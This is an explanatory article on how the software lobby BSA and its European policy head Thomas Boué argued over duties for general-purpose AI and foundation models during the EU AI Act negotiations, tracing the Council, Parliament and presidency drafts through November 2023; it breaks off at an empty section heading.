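# Thomas Boué and BSA on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

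## Who Thomas Boué and BSA are, and how the AI Act first assigned responsibility

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. For much of that time, the EU's institutions disagreed over general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many different purposes. One example is the language model behind ChatGPT, which one company develops and thousands of others build into their products. BSA, the trade association of business software companies, wanted the law to regulate high-risk uses of AI and not the general-purpose models beneath them. Thomas Boué heads BSA's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

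### Boué and the association

Boué is a lobbyist with legal training. According to BSA's biography, he advises its members on legal developments and presents the industry's views to European and national policymakers. Before joining BSA, he represented technology and telecoms clients before the EU institutions for Weber Shandwick, a communications consultancy, and before that he lobbied in Brussels for the Paris Chamber of Commerce. AI has not always been his main subject. BSA's biography lists security and privacy as the fields he leads on, and an older profile from CPDP, a data protection conference, mentions AI near the end, next to cloud computing. A more recent profile, Atlassian's *Thomas Boué*, lists AI governance first and adds the title of vice-president.

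BSA is based in Washington. During the negotiations it called itself BSA | The Software Alliance, and it now goes by Business Software Alliance. It had 45 members in March 2023, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). That September, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, named many of them to a US Senate subcommittee, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, Adobe, Databricks, Workday and Zoom (Espinel, *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, 2023).

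A few of these companies, including Microsoft and IBM, developed large models, but most of the products Espinel described to the senators were applications. The pharmacy chain Walgreens uses a Databricks platform to forecast demand across nearly 9,000 shops. Employers use Workday's software to recommend training to staff, and Zendesk's software sorts customer queries by what the customer wants. In each case a BSA member makes the software and another organisation uses it.

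That pattern explains most of BSA's interest in how a law divides its duties. A vendor that sells one product to thousands of customers cannot easily answer for everything they do with it. If the law attaches duties to the product, the vendor must meet them even when most uses are harmless. Attaching the duties to particular uses instead shifts much of the work to whoever chose those uses.

Software companies' interests were not quite uniform, though. Upstream providers develop general-purpose models or systems that others build on, while downstream providers build AI systems on someone else's model and put them on the market. A downstream provider responsible for a finished product needs information about the underlying model that only the upstream provider has. A rule that relieves the upstream provider of obligations can therefore leave the downstream provider responsible without that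 information, so an association of software makers has reason to care about both.

Several of the best-known model developers did not belong to BSA at the time. Google, Meta and OpenAI are all missing from its 2021 and 2023 membership lists. Cohere, which develops models for businesses, joined in May 2024 (BSA, 2024) and OpenAI in July (BSA, 2024), both after the negotiations had ended. BSA's campaign therefore should not be equated with OpenAI's, although Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was a member throughout.

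### How the EU made the law

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament each amend it and must then agree on one text. The Council's agreed negotiating position is called its "general approach", which *Council of EU* (2022) describes as its common position. Once both sides have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed negotiations, called trilogues, to settle the wording. The final trilogue on the AI Act lasted 37 hours, according to Breton, the commissioner responsible, in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023).

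Most of the dates in the Act's history come from *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach, with articles on general-purpose AI systems |
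| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position, with duties for foundation models |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

ChatGPT came out six days before the Council settled its position. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators, and the Parliament was the first institution to take full account of it in a draft. But the legal difficulty predated ChatGPT and came from how the Commission had assigned responsibility in 2021.

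### Purpose, risk class, duties

The European Commission built its proposal on a risk-based approach, in which legal duties depend on how risky a use of AI is. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* says the proposal imposes regulatory burdens only where an AI system is likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. A lawyer would have determined a company's duties under the proposal in three steps.

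The starting point was the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defined as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company's description of what its product was for therefore strongly affected its own legal position.

The purpose then placed the system in one of four risk classes:

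- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission proposed to ban a handful of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- **High risk.** A system could enter this class as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a machine, a toy or a medical device. It could also enter because its use was on a list in Annex III, which covered areas such as employment, border control and the courts.
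- **Limited risk.** Chatbots belonged here, as Pingen (2021) noted, and their providers owed only some transparency, chiefly telling people that they were dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and the like had no duties at all.

Nearly all the duties applied to high-risk systems. They covered risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider had to meet them and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, though in most cases the provider could carry out the assessment itself. The "user", which later drafts call the deployer, is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. It had the lighter duties of following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs.

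Software that ranks job applicants is an example of the scheme working as the Commission intended. The maker sells it for recruitment, which is on the Annex III list, so the maker must check the training data, write the documentation and design the product for human oversight. The employer who buys it follows the manual. The scheme depends on both companies knowing from the start what the product is for, as they do here.

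### Boué's response on the day

In a statement that BSA (2021) issued on the day of the proposal, Boué said the association was pleased that the Commission had "focused on high-risk uses", which he called "a sound approach" that BSA had consistently advocated. He also asked EU policymakers to work with partners abroad rather than draft the law in isolation, and to involve a broad range of interested parties in drafting and implementing it.

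"Building trust in AI is a shared responsibility," Boué said in the statement, and he went on to name governments, companies and civil society. He did not discuss how developers and their customers should split the duties, and he did not mention general-purpose AI. The division of responsibility between companies later became central to BSA's case, so it is easy to read too much into his remark.

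### A product with no single purpose

Suppose a company sells anyone access to a model that analyses text. One customer uses it to summarise meeting minutes, which carries minimal risk. Another uses the same model to rank job applicants, which is on the high-risk list. The developer has specified no particular use, so the first of the three steps cannot be completed, and the other two depend on it.

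Academics and policy analysts have described the problem similarly. Gstrein and colleagues observe that general-purpose AI, by definition, has no specific purpose that would place it in a risk class. According to Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024), the Act is essentially a product safety law, and such laws suit products with one purpose, because the risks of that purpose can be assessed in advance. Boine and Rolnick (2023) subtitled their paper *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* "trying to fit a square peg ...".

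The Commission's assumption had been reasonable for traditional machine learning. As Gstrein and colleagues recount, developers needed a new set of labelled data and a new model for every task, so each model had one purpose. Developers train a foundation model, by contrast, on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The Parliament added the term "foundation model" to its draft in 2023.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, BSA sent the EU institutions a position paper, *BSA Recommendations on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that discussed general-purpose AI at some length. BSA argued that developers often make such AI before they know where it will be used, and that they cannot tell whether a given customer's use counts as high-risk. As BSA read the proposal, developers had to either meet every requirement of the Act, whether or not their product was high-risk,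 or forbid customers by contract to use it in any area the Act covered. BSA also thought it unclear whether a customer's actions could later make a developer subject to the high-risk duties.

Article 28 of the proposal allowed responsibility to shift. A user or other third party became the provider if it changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modified one. But this applied only to systems that were already high-risk, and a general-purpose tool was not. BSA asked for an additional category, under which anyone who used, trained or modified a general-purpose system in a way that made it high-risk would count as the provider. BSA did not want the original developer, or the suppliers of software components and pre-trained models, to count as providers.

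BSA based its 2021 request on a principle from the Commission's 2020 White Paper, that duties should fall on the actor best placed to address the risk. The principle is sensible, but it assigns different duties to different actors. Two years after the request, Espinel told the US Senate that a developer is well positioned to describe the data used to train a system, while a deployer knows how people use it, who oversees it and what complaints come in. By that reasoning, the deployer should handle human oversight, and the upstream developer should do at least part of the work on training data. BSA's request would have made the customer the provider, responsible for all of these duties. BSA's paper said that developers and deployers should both have clear responsibilities, and it pointed to a recital on cooperation between providers and users, but it proposed no specific duty for the upstream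 company to hand over what the customer would need.

In written comments to the Council of the EU (2021) that autumn, Belgium raised the related question of whether the user, the developer or the supplier was responsible for reducing a risk or repairing damage. It also asked whether the parties could settle this by contract, and warned that all the responsibility could then pass to the user. This was a practical danger, because a large software vendor usually writes the contract.

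BSA wanted lawmakers to distinguish AI "models" from AI "systems", and the final law depends on that distinction. A footnote in BSA's paper described a model as something that typically performs a single function and that a customer might combine with other models into a broader system. That description is now outdated, because the models at the centre of the 2023 dispute could do almost anything with text.

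### Who spoke for BSA in 2022 and 2023

The 2021 paper listed Matteo Quattrocchi, not Boué, as its contact. Quattrocchi was then a senior manager in BSA's policy team for the region and later became a director. He had already been BSA's spokesman when it launched its recommendations for the coming law (BSA, 2020), and he remained its public voice on the subject. In September 2022 he put BSA's case in a news report, *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022). That November he criticized the Council's text in BSA's *EU AI Act Should Maintain High-Risk Approach to Advance Digital Transformation* (2022), and he later welcomed the political agreement on BSA's behalf (BSA, 2023).

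BSA also signed joint statements in those years. It led an appeal by ten associations against the proposals on general-purpose AI (BSA, 2022). It was one of about fifteen signatories to a letter reported in Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023), and it signed DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) during the last weeks of the trilogues. Joint statements are compromises among their signatories, so they are weaker evidence of BSA's exact position than its own papers, and even weaker evidence of any one person's.

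Boué's own part is harder to establish. He oversaw BSA's policy work in the region, so he probably knew and approved of these positions. The German register for March 2023 lists him as the only BSA employee who directly lobbied the parliament and government there, but it does not record what he told them. He made the argument about models in his own name only in November 2024, when the law was already in force. In a remark to Economist Impact that BSA (2024) reposted, he praised the Act for recognising that risks emerge along the whole AI value chain, "rather than regulating the underlying models". That description fits the Act's rules on high-risk uses better than its chapter on general-purpose models, which the negotiators had added by then.

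## The Council's 2022 text and the objection to high-risk duties for upstream providers

In late 2021 Slovenia held the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months and writes the compromise drafts. Its draft contained an Article 52a, under which selling a general-purpose AI system would not by itself give a company any duties. Anyone who used the system for a purpose that the Act regulated, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider. BSA had proposed almost the same rule in August 2021, and the final Act has a similar one in Article 25.

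France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed Slovenia's approach. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Slovenia's article and added three new ones, numbered 4a to 4c. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that the new articles brought general-purpose systems within the Act if customers might use them as high-risk systems. France wanted a fairer split of duties between the companies that make general-purpose AI and those that build high-risk products with it.

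The Czech presidency revised the articles in September and October. The member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to the revised text on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

### What Articles 4a to 4c required

The ambassadors sent ministers the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which has the same title as the earlier Czech drafts. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. Customers can use such a system in many contexts and build it into other systems. The definition also covers open-source software.

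That definition covers far more than large language models. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a policy brief from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, points out that it would also cover the kind of ready-made models, such as those for detecting objects, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offered through their cloud services.

Article 4b applied to any general-purpose AI system that customers might use as a high-risk system or as a component of one, whether or not anyone had done so. The Commission's risk classes depended on a product's intended purpose, which a general-purpose tool lacks, so the Council's text treated every reference to the intended purpose of these systems as a reference to their possible high-risk uses. This solved the legal problem, but BSA objected that it made a developer's duties depend on what its customers might do.

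The provider would have to meet the same requirements as the maker of a high-risk product, from risk management to human oversight. It would also have to assess its own conformity, monitor the system after sale and keep the technical documentation for ten years. The self-assessment would be slightly lighter than usual because it would leave out the check on the company's quality management system. The provider would also have to give companies building high-risk systems the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets.

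Most of this would have waited for an implementing act, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under a law already in force. The Commission would have had 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to adopt one, under a procedure that gave member states the final say. It would have had to "specify and adapt" the requirements based on technical feasibility, the AI value chain and the market. In its press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Council of the EU also promised a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, but neither appears in Article 4b. The Council also left unclear how far the Commission could adapt a requirement, such as whether it could have dropped human oversight for a model that had no particular use yet.

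Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if the provider excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it was not valid if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take measures to prevent further misuse.

The Czech presidency had made the French draft more flexible, but it had also lengthened the list of requirements:

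| | French draft, May 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements | A selection, without record-keeping or human oversight | All of them, as adapted by the Commission |
| When they apply | Directly, with the Act | From the date set by the implementing act |
| What triggers action on misuse | "Statistically significant trends" | Any misuse the provider detects or hears of |
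| Action required | All necessary measures | Necessary and proportionate measures |
| Small and medium-sized companies | Exempt | Exempt, with a safeguard against larger companies using them to avoid the rules |

### The ten associations' objections

On 27 September 2022, BSA and nine other industry associations urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. According to BSA's release, they had four objections:

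- The proposals would overturn the Act's risk-based approach.
- They would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI.
- They would severely affect open-source development in Europe.
- They would undermine the uptake of AI, innovation and digital transformation.

The associations had a good case on the risk-based approach. In a paper that Tech Monitor quoted, they argued that the Act "would no longer regulate specific high-risk scenarios, but a whole technology". BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, similarly wrote that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of that approach. The associations overstated the point, since Article 4c exempted any provider that could exclude high-risk uses in good faith. But a company that wanted to allow those uses would have had high-risk duties even if all its customers used the product harmlessly.

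Their claim about uptake is more doubtful. If the upstream provider has no duties, a customer that uses a model for a high-risk purpose must meet all the requirements itself. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, cited an argument by ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, that small firms might find this too burdensome or even impossible. These firms could then lose access to the most advanced systems, so an exemption meant to encourage adoption could reduce it among smaller companies.

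Matteo Quattrocchi, BSA's policy director, made a more moderate request. He told Tech Monitor that the Act needed to be clearer about how developers and deployers share responsibility, with each duty going to whoever is "best placed" to deal with the problem. The French presidency had similarly defended its articles as a fair sharing of responsibilities along the value chain. Both sides accepted the principle, so the dispute was about which duties an upstream provider can carry out.

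### The document tool

The associations illustrated their objection with the example of a developer whose AI extracts relevant information from documents, such as university transcripts and government forms. Customers would adapt the tool for their own purposes. According to Tech Monitor, the developer would have to assess risks in advance across very different sectors and future uses, and monitor the tool continuously. The associations saw a possible conflict between this monitoring and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because customers could use the tool to extract personal data.

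In the example, complying with Article 4b might involve a lot of work. A university could use the tool to rank applicants by their grades, an employer to screen candidates, a welfare office to check claims and a border agency to process visa applications. All of these uses fall in areas on the Act's high-risk list, though another customer might use the same tool only to file restaurant receipts. A misread grade might keep someone out of university, and a misread date on a benefit claim might leave a family without income. The developer doesn't know whether a clerk will check the result or how easily the person can appeal, and both affect how serious an error becomes.

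The example is less convincing for faults that appear in every use. If the tool misread handwriting, or handled Romanian transcripts worse than German ones, all of these customers would have the same problem. The developer could find it more easily than any of them, because it has the training data and needs to test only once. The difficulty with monitoring also looks manageable, since a developer could collect complaints and error reports without reading its customers' documents, although it would learn less that way.

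Mozilla described a comparable case in which company A uses company B's text model to summarise writing samples from job applicants, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on samples from earlier applicants. A cannot document the model's design or B's original training data, which may be trade secrets. B does not know exactly how A uses the summaries and has no access to A's fine-tuning data, so it can hardly test the model for that use or plan human oversight.

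Mozilla concluded that B should meet every requirement it can, undergo the conformity assessment and give A the information A lacks, while A oversees the system and tests it in realistic conditions. This answers the associations better than simply defending the Council's text. Their example shows that a developer cannot do everything on the high-risk list, but that is no reason to exempt it from all duties.

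Other positions fell between full high-risk duties and none. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2022) proposed "soft commitments" for providers of general-purpose models. It also wanted the Act to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on models they could reach only through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model without giving access to the model itself. Companies would otherwise sell systems they could not fully observe or control.

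### What the Council had conceded by November

The associations published their statement four days after the Czech presidency substantially changed the proposal. The Council of the EU's draft of 23 September replaced direct application of the high-risk requirements with the implementing act. The draft was restricted, so the associations may not have seen it in time. Tech Monitor's article on their statement describes only the French plan from May.

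The Council of the EU's draft of 19 October added the particular features of the AI value chain to what the Commission had to consider. It also made clear that providers of general-purpose AI could take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision, and could apply voluntary codes of conduct. Breaches of the new articles became punishable by fines. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, fines under the November text could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

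These changes partly addressed the complaint about impossible obligations, since the Commission could now adjust a requirement that an upstream provider had no way to meet. But they did not leave general-purpose AI out, which was BSA's main demand.

When the ambassadors reached their agreement on 18 November, BSA published a statement by Quattrocchi. He asked lawmakers to clarify the definition of high-risk AI and called the inclusion of general-purpose AI "more problematic". BSA feared that high-risk obligations for systems with many low-risk uses would harm the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Quattrocchi did not mention the implementing act or the exclusion clause, the two features that most limited those obligations. Boué appears in neither this release nor the one from September.

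BSA could reasonably have objected to the implementing act as well, because companies could not know in advance what it would require. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, argued that legislators, not the EU's administration, should settle such a central question. Mozilla was willing to let the Commission settle details but feared that the companies with the most money for lobbying would get the duties weakened out of public view. The Parliament later wrote its requirements for foundation models directly into its version of the law, in Article 28b.

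### Harm from components and the exclusion clause

Adam Leon Smith of Dragonfly, who represented UK industry in the EU's AI standards group, responded to the associations in Tech Monitor. He said that general-purpose components "can be the cause of the harm" that the Act is meant to prevent, and that the risk is arguably greater when customers use them in ways their developers did not foresee. He also thought the burden was small, because a developer only had to write a usage limitation into the instructions, "an extra line or two" in legal documents that usually accompany software anyway.

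Each reply has merit, but they weaken each other. A sentence in the manual does not repair a faulty component that causes harm. The easier it is for developers to use the exclusion clause, the less the Council's text addresses the harm Leon Smith described.

The clause also helped developers less than he suggested. The developer of the document tool could hardly advertise it for university transcripts and government forms while excluding education and public services in good faith. If it honestly excluded those uses, it would lose those customers. Article 4c thus wrote into an explicit rule much the same choice that BSA had complained about in 2021, between complying fully and forbidding regulated uses.

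Critics of the industry attacked the clause for letting developers avoid responsibility. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a policy brief with researchers from other organisations and more than 50 signatories. They argued that general-purpose models carry risks that companies cannot effectively mitigate "at the application layer", meaning in the finished products that use them. They wanted developers held accountable for the data and design they choose. They called the standard legal disclaimer a "dangerous loophole", because a large company could use one to pass sole responsibility to customers who lack the resources or access to deal with the risks.

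Mozilla's hiring example supports the claim about access. If bias in B's original training data affects the summaries, A can check the results and perhaps correct some of them, but it cannot inspect that data. However, the two briefs are not independent evidence, because Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz helped lead the AI Now brief and was a contact for Mozilla's.

The brief makes a strong case for some duties on developers, but a weaker one for those in Article 4b, several of which depend on knowing how the AI will be used. Its signatories themselves warned regulators against narrow evaluation methods that could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

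### Open-source developers

*The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defends the associations' complaint about open source more fully. It argues that open-source models, which anyone can use freely, spread influence over AI beyond the large technology companies and let outside researchers study how such models fail. One of its examples is Bloom, a language model that covers 46 human languages. More than 900 researchers developed it on a French government supercomputer, in a collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face. Brookings discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, though the argument does not obviously favour Google, which sells access to its own models.

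Brookings preferred the Council's earlier approach, which exempted open-source models until someone used them for hiring or in a dangerous product. It argued that the Act would cover them at that point anyway. It feared that under the new text, developers would not know how national regulators would interpret the rules, and might be sued by companies trying to shift the blame for a disaster. It expected some developers to respond by not releasing their models.

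This objection also counters Leon Smith's point about a line or two in the instructions. A company that offers a model through an API can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but an open-source developer can't control copies that others have already downloaded. Brookings therefore considered it impossible for such developers to monitor and prevent misuse. The final Council text required somewhat less, since providers had to act only when they detected misuse or heard of it, and their measures had to be proportionate. It is still hard to say what measures an open-source developer could have taken.

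The Council's definitions also left doubt about non-commercial open-source releases. They explicitly cover open-source systems, but they define making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A volunteer group could have argued that its release was not commercial and so fell outside the rules, but it would have needed legal advice to know whether the argument was sound. Mozilla proposed to resolve this by exempting open-source models that nobody offers as a commercial service, provided that their developers publish the information that companies building on them need to comply.

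## The Parliament's foundation-model duties and the tiered approach in 2023

The Council's text of December 2022 imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI only if customers might use it as a high-risk system or build it into one. The European Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 removed that condition. Its new Article 28b imposed duties on the provider of every foundation model.

### Duties for every foundation model

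Article 28b applied whether a company sold its model separately, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. Before putting the model on the market, the provider had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove
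- use only datasets with appropriate data governance, including checks on sources and possible biases
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, using methods such as evaluation by independent experts
- apply standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and make the model's energy consumption measurable
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years
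- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Providers of models for generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or video, also had to meet the Act's transparency rules for chatbots, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training. A company that turned someone else's foundation model into a generative product had the same duties.

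The Council had started from the list of duties for high-risk products and left the Commission to adapt it, whereas the Parliament wrote a list for models directly into the law and left out human oversight. Most of the Parliament's duties suit an upstream provider because they concern faults that appear in every use. The first duty is harder for such a provider to meet, because the risk to democracy or fundamental rights depends heavily on what people do with the model. The Parliament's text also had no equivalent of the Council's exclusion clause, so a developer could not avoid Article 28b by ruling out high-risk uses.

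The Parliament also rewrote Article 28, which covers how responsibility moves between companies. Anyone who substantially modified a general-purpose system so that it became high-risk would become its provider, much as BSA had asked in 2021. But the original company would owe the new provider technical documentation, information about the system's capabilities and technical access. The same duties applied when a customer built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system. A further article protected start-ups and smaller companies from unfair terms imposed by their suppliers, including terms that passed on the Act's fines. This partly addressed Belgium's 2021 warning that contracts could push all the responsibility onto the customer.

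In *AI Act Trilogue*, a paper for the policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), Bas (2023) argued that the new Article 28 was still too easy on developers, because those who can stop being the provider have less reason to take responsibility for their models. Bas preferred joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full damages from either company.

### BSA's statements from May to September

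The Parliament released its report on the Act on 11 May, and Matteo Quattrocchi responded for BSA the same day (BSA, 2023). He was pleased that lawmakers had tried to clarify the concept of high risk and to define AI in line with international standards. BSA and thirteen other organisations had asked for both earlier that year in a joint paper, which Mangin reported in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

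The change to the high-risk classification mattered to software vendors. Under the text adopted in June, AI in one of the listed areas was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its product posed no such risk could notify the national authority, which had three months to object.

Quattrocchi criticised the rules on foundation models and the division of responsibilities, saying they took too little account of companies' different roles and business models and of the many uses of AI. He is right about business models, since Article 28b put the same duties on a volunteer project and on a company selling access to millions. His point about roles is weaker, at least against the June text, which separated the work of upstream and downstream providers more carefully than the Commission had. He added that the rules would probably not address some concerns about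 specific applications of foundation models, but he didn't name any, and the Parliament had kept the separate duties for high-risk applications.

BSA returned to high-risk uses on 20 September, when it published a paper asking negotiators for a "precise and feasible" definition of them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions* (2023).

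Nine days later BSA signed the letter from fifteen associations, which BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) reproduces in full. The signatories wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and foundation models only in high-risk applications. They asked that developers be allowed to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for third parties' actions. They also wanted a fair balance of responsibilities, with companies sharing relevant information along the value chain. CCIA Europe, the technology association that led the letter, warned that strict requirements for the "basic building blocks" of AI would soon be outdated.

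In 2021 BSA had complained that a developer's only alternative to full compliance was to forbid certain uses. By September 2023 it was asking for the right to forbid them, because under the Parliament's text a ban would not have exempted the developer from the duties. Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* opposed any such exemption and argued that a "boilerplate legal disclaimer" should not free the original developer of responsibility. BSA's request is also in tension with its request about sharing information, since a developer that has banned a use has little reason to help customers comply with the rules for it.

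None of these documents includes a statement by Boué. His closest remark, from November 2024 and reposted by BSA, gave the example of a company that licenses a model and refines it with its own data, "which can introduce bias". That is a good reason to hold the downstream company responsible for its own data, but it does not cover bias already in the model when the company licensed it, which Article 28b was partly meant to address.

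### The Spanish presidency's tiers

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile the two texts. It proposed a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for the most capable ones. The Council of the EU's note of 17 October sets out the plan.

Every provider would document its model and training process, evaluate the model against standard benchmarks, inform downstream providers and let them test it. "Very capable" models, meaning those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which might not yet be fully understood, would also undergo red-teaming, in which outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Their providers would also have to assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones such as mass disinformation, and independent auditors would check the providers' compliance.

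The presidency had no direct way to measure such abilities, so it proposed to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold would match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A model above it would count as very capable unless the provider could show otherwise. A new AI Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable, for example after a warning from scientists.

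Separate duties would apply to general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. A provider that excluded high-risk uses would now have to detect and prevent them instead of only ruling them out in the manual.

After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal along these lines seemed within reach, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The two sides still disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament thought the decision was important enough to be made in the Act itself. On 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain duties for foundation models, with the power to demand access to the models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

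### France, Germany and Italy object

The plan collapsed two days later, when France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

The three governments argued in a joint paper on 18 November that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. BSA had been making this argument since 2021. Instead of "untested norms", the governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase quoted in Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. Sanctions could follow only after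 repeated breaches and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023).

Industrial policy was part of the reason for the change of course. Taylor Wessing attributes the change to pressure from domestic AI companies, especially Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. Mistral's Arthur Mensch also objected on principle. In remarks quoted by Willison (2023), he compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C, arguing that governments ban malware but do not regulate C, even though it can be used to write malware.

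The comparison with C fails in an important respect, because a programming language has almost no effect on what a program decides, whereas a language model brings what it learned in training, including biases that its customers did not choose and may not notice. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* also rejected the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model, and pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access.

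In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis sharply criticised the three governments' plan. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory with no means of enforcing it, and argued that the plan would move all compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. To explain how the plan had got so far, Bareis cited campaign groups' figures showing that large technology companies spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU, and that industry lobbyists had 192 of the 271 meetings the Commission held on two earlier digital laws. Bareis also argued that closed trilogues favour those who can afford to follow them.

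The point about costs is the strongest, and it applies to many BSA members, which build products on other companies' models. The evidence on lobbying is weaker. Meetings about other laws do not show who changed minds on this one, and the companies most often blamed for the November revolt were two European start-ups, which Bareis groups with Meta and Alphabet as "BigTech". Heavy lobbying is a reason to examine an argument closely, but it does not refute the argument. Bareis asserts that foundation models are high-risk, which is the claim BSA disputed. The paper did allow for sanctions eventually, although a company could have caused serious harm once and paid nothing.

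### How the talks resumed

On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", defined as a model able to perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Providers would describe their models in short documents called model cards. Those whose models posed a systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would have to do more. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice. Its text did not mention sanctions.

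Negotiators took this as their new starting point, but a meeting on 27 November ended without progress. The Parliament could accept a code if the law kept some basic duties, along with binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

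Yet the presidency's own draft, which the Council of the EU circulated a day later, did contain duties. Developers could show they complied by following a Commission-approved code or by other adequate means.

| | Presidency's plan, 17 October | Presidency's draft, 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Document and evaluate the model, inform downstream providers and let them test it | Document and evaluate the model, inform downstream providers |
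| Most capable models | Outside red-teaming, risk assessment and mitigation, independent compliance checks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity |
| How to identify them | Compute of the best models expected in 2024–25 | More than 10^26 operations in training, or at least 10,000 business users in the EU |
| Widely used systems | Separate duties | No separate duties |
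| Codes | Voluntary, for the most capable models | A way to show compliance, for all models |

The most intrusive duties, external red-teaming and independent audits, were gone. The tiers remained, as did a version of the Council's old rule for systems that customers could use directly for high-risk purposes. A provider that wanted to exclude those uses would have to block them by technical means, such as making the system refuse certain requests. Eunews reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the tiers when the December trilogue opened.

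### The joint statement of 27 November

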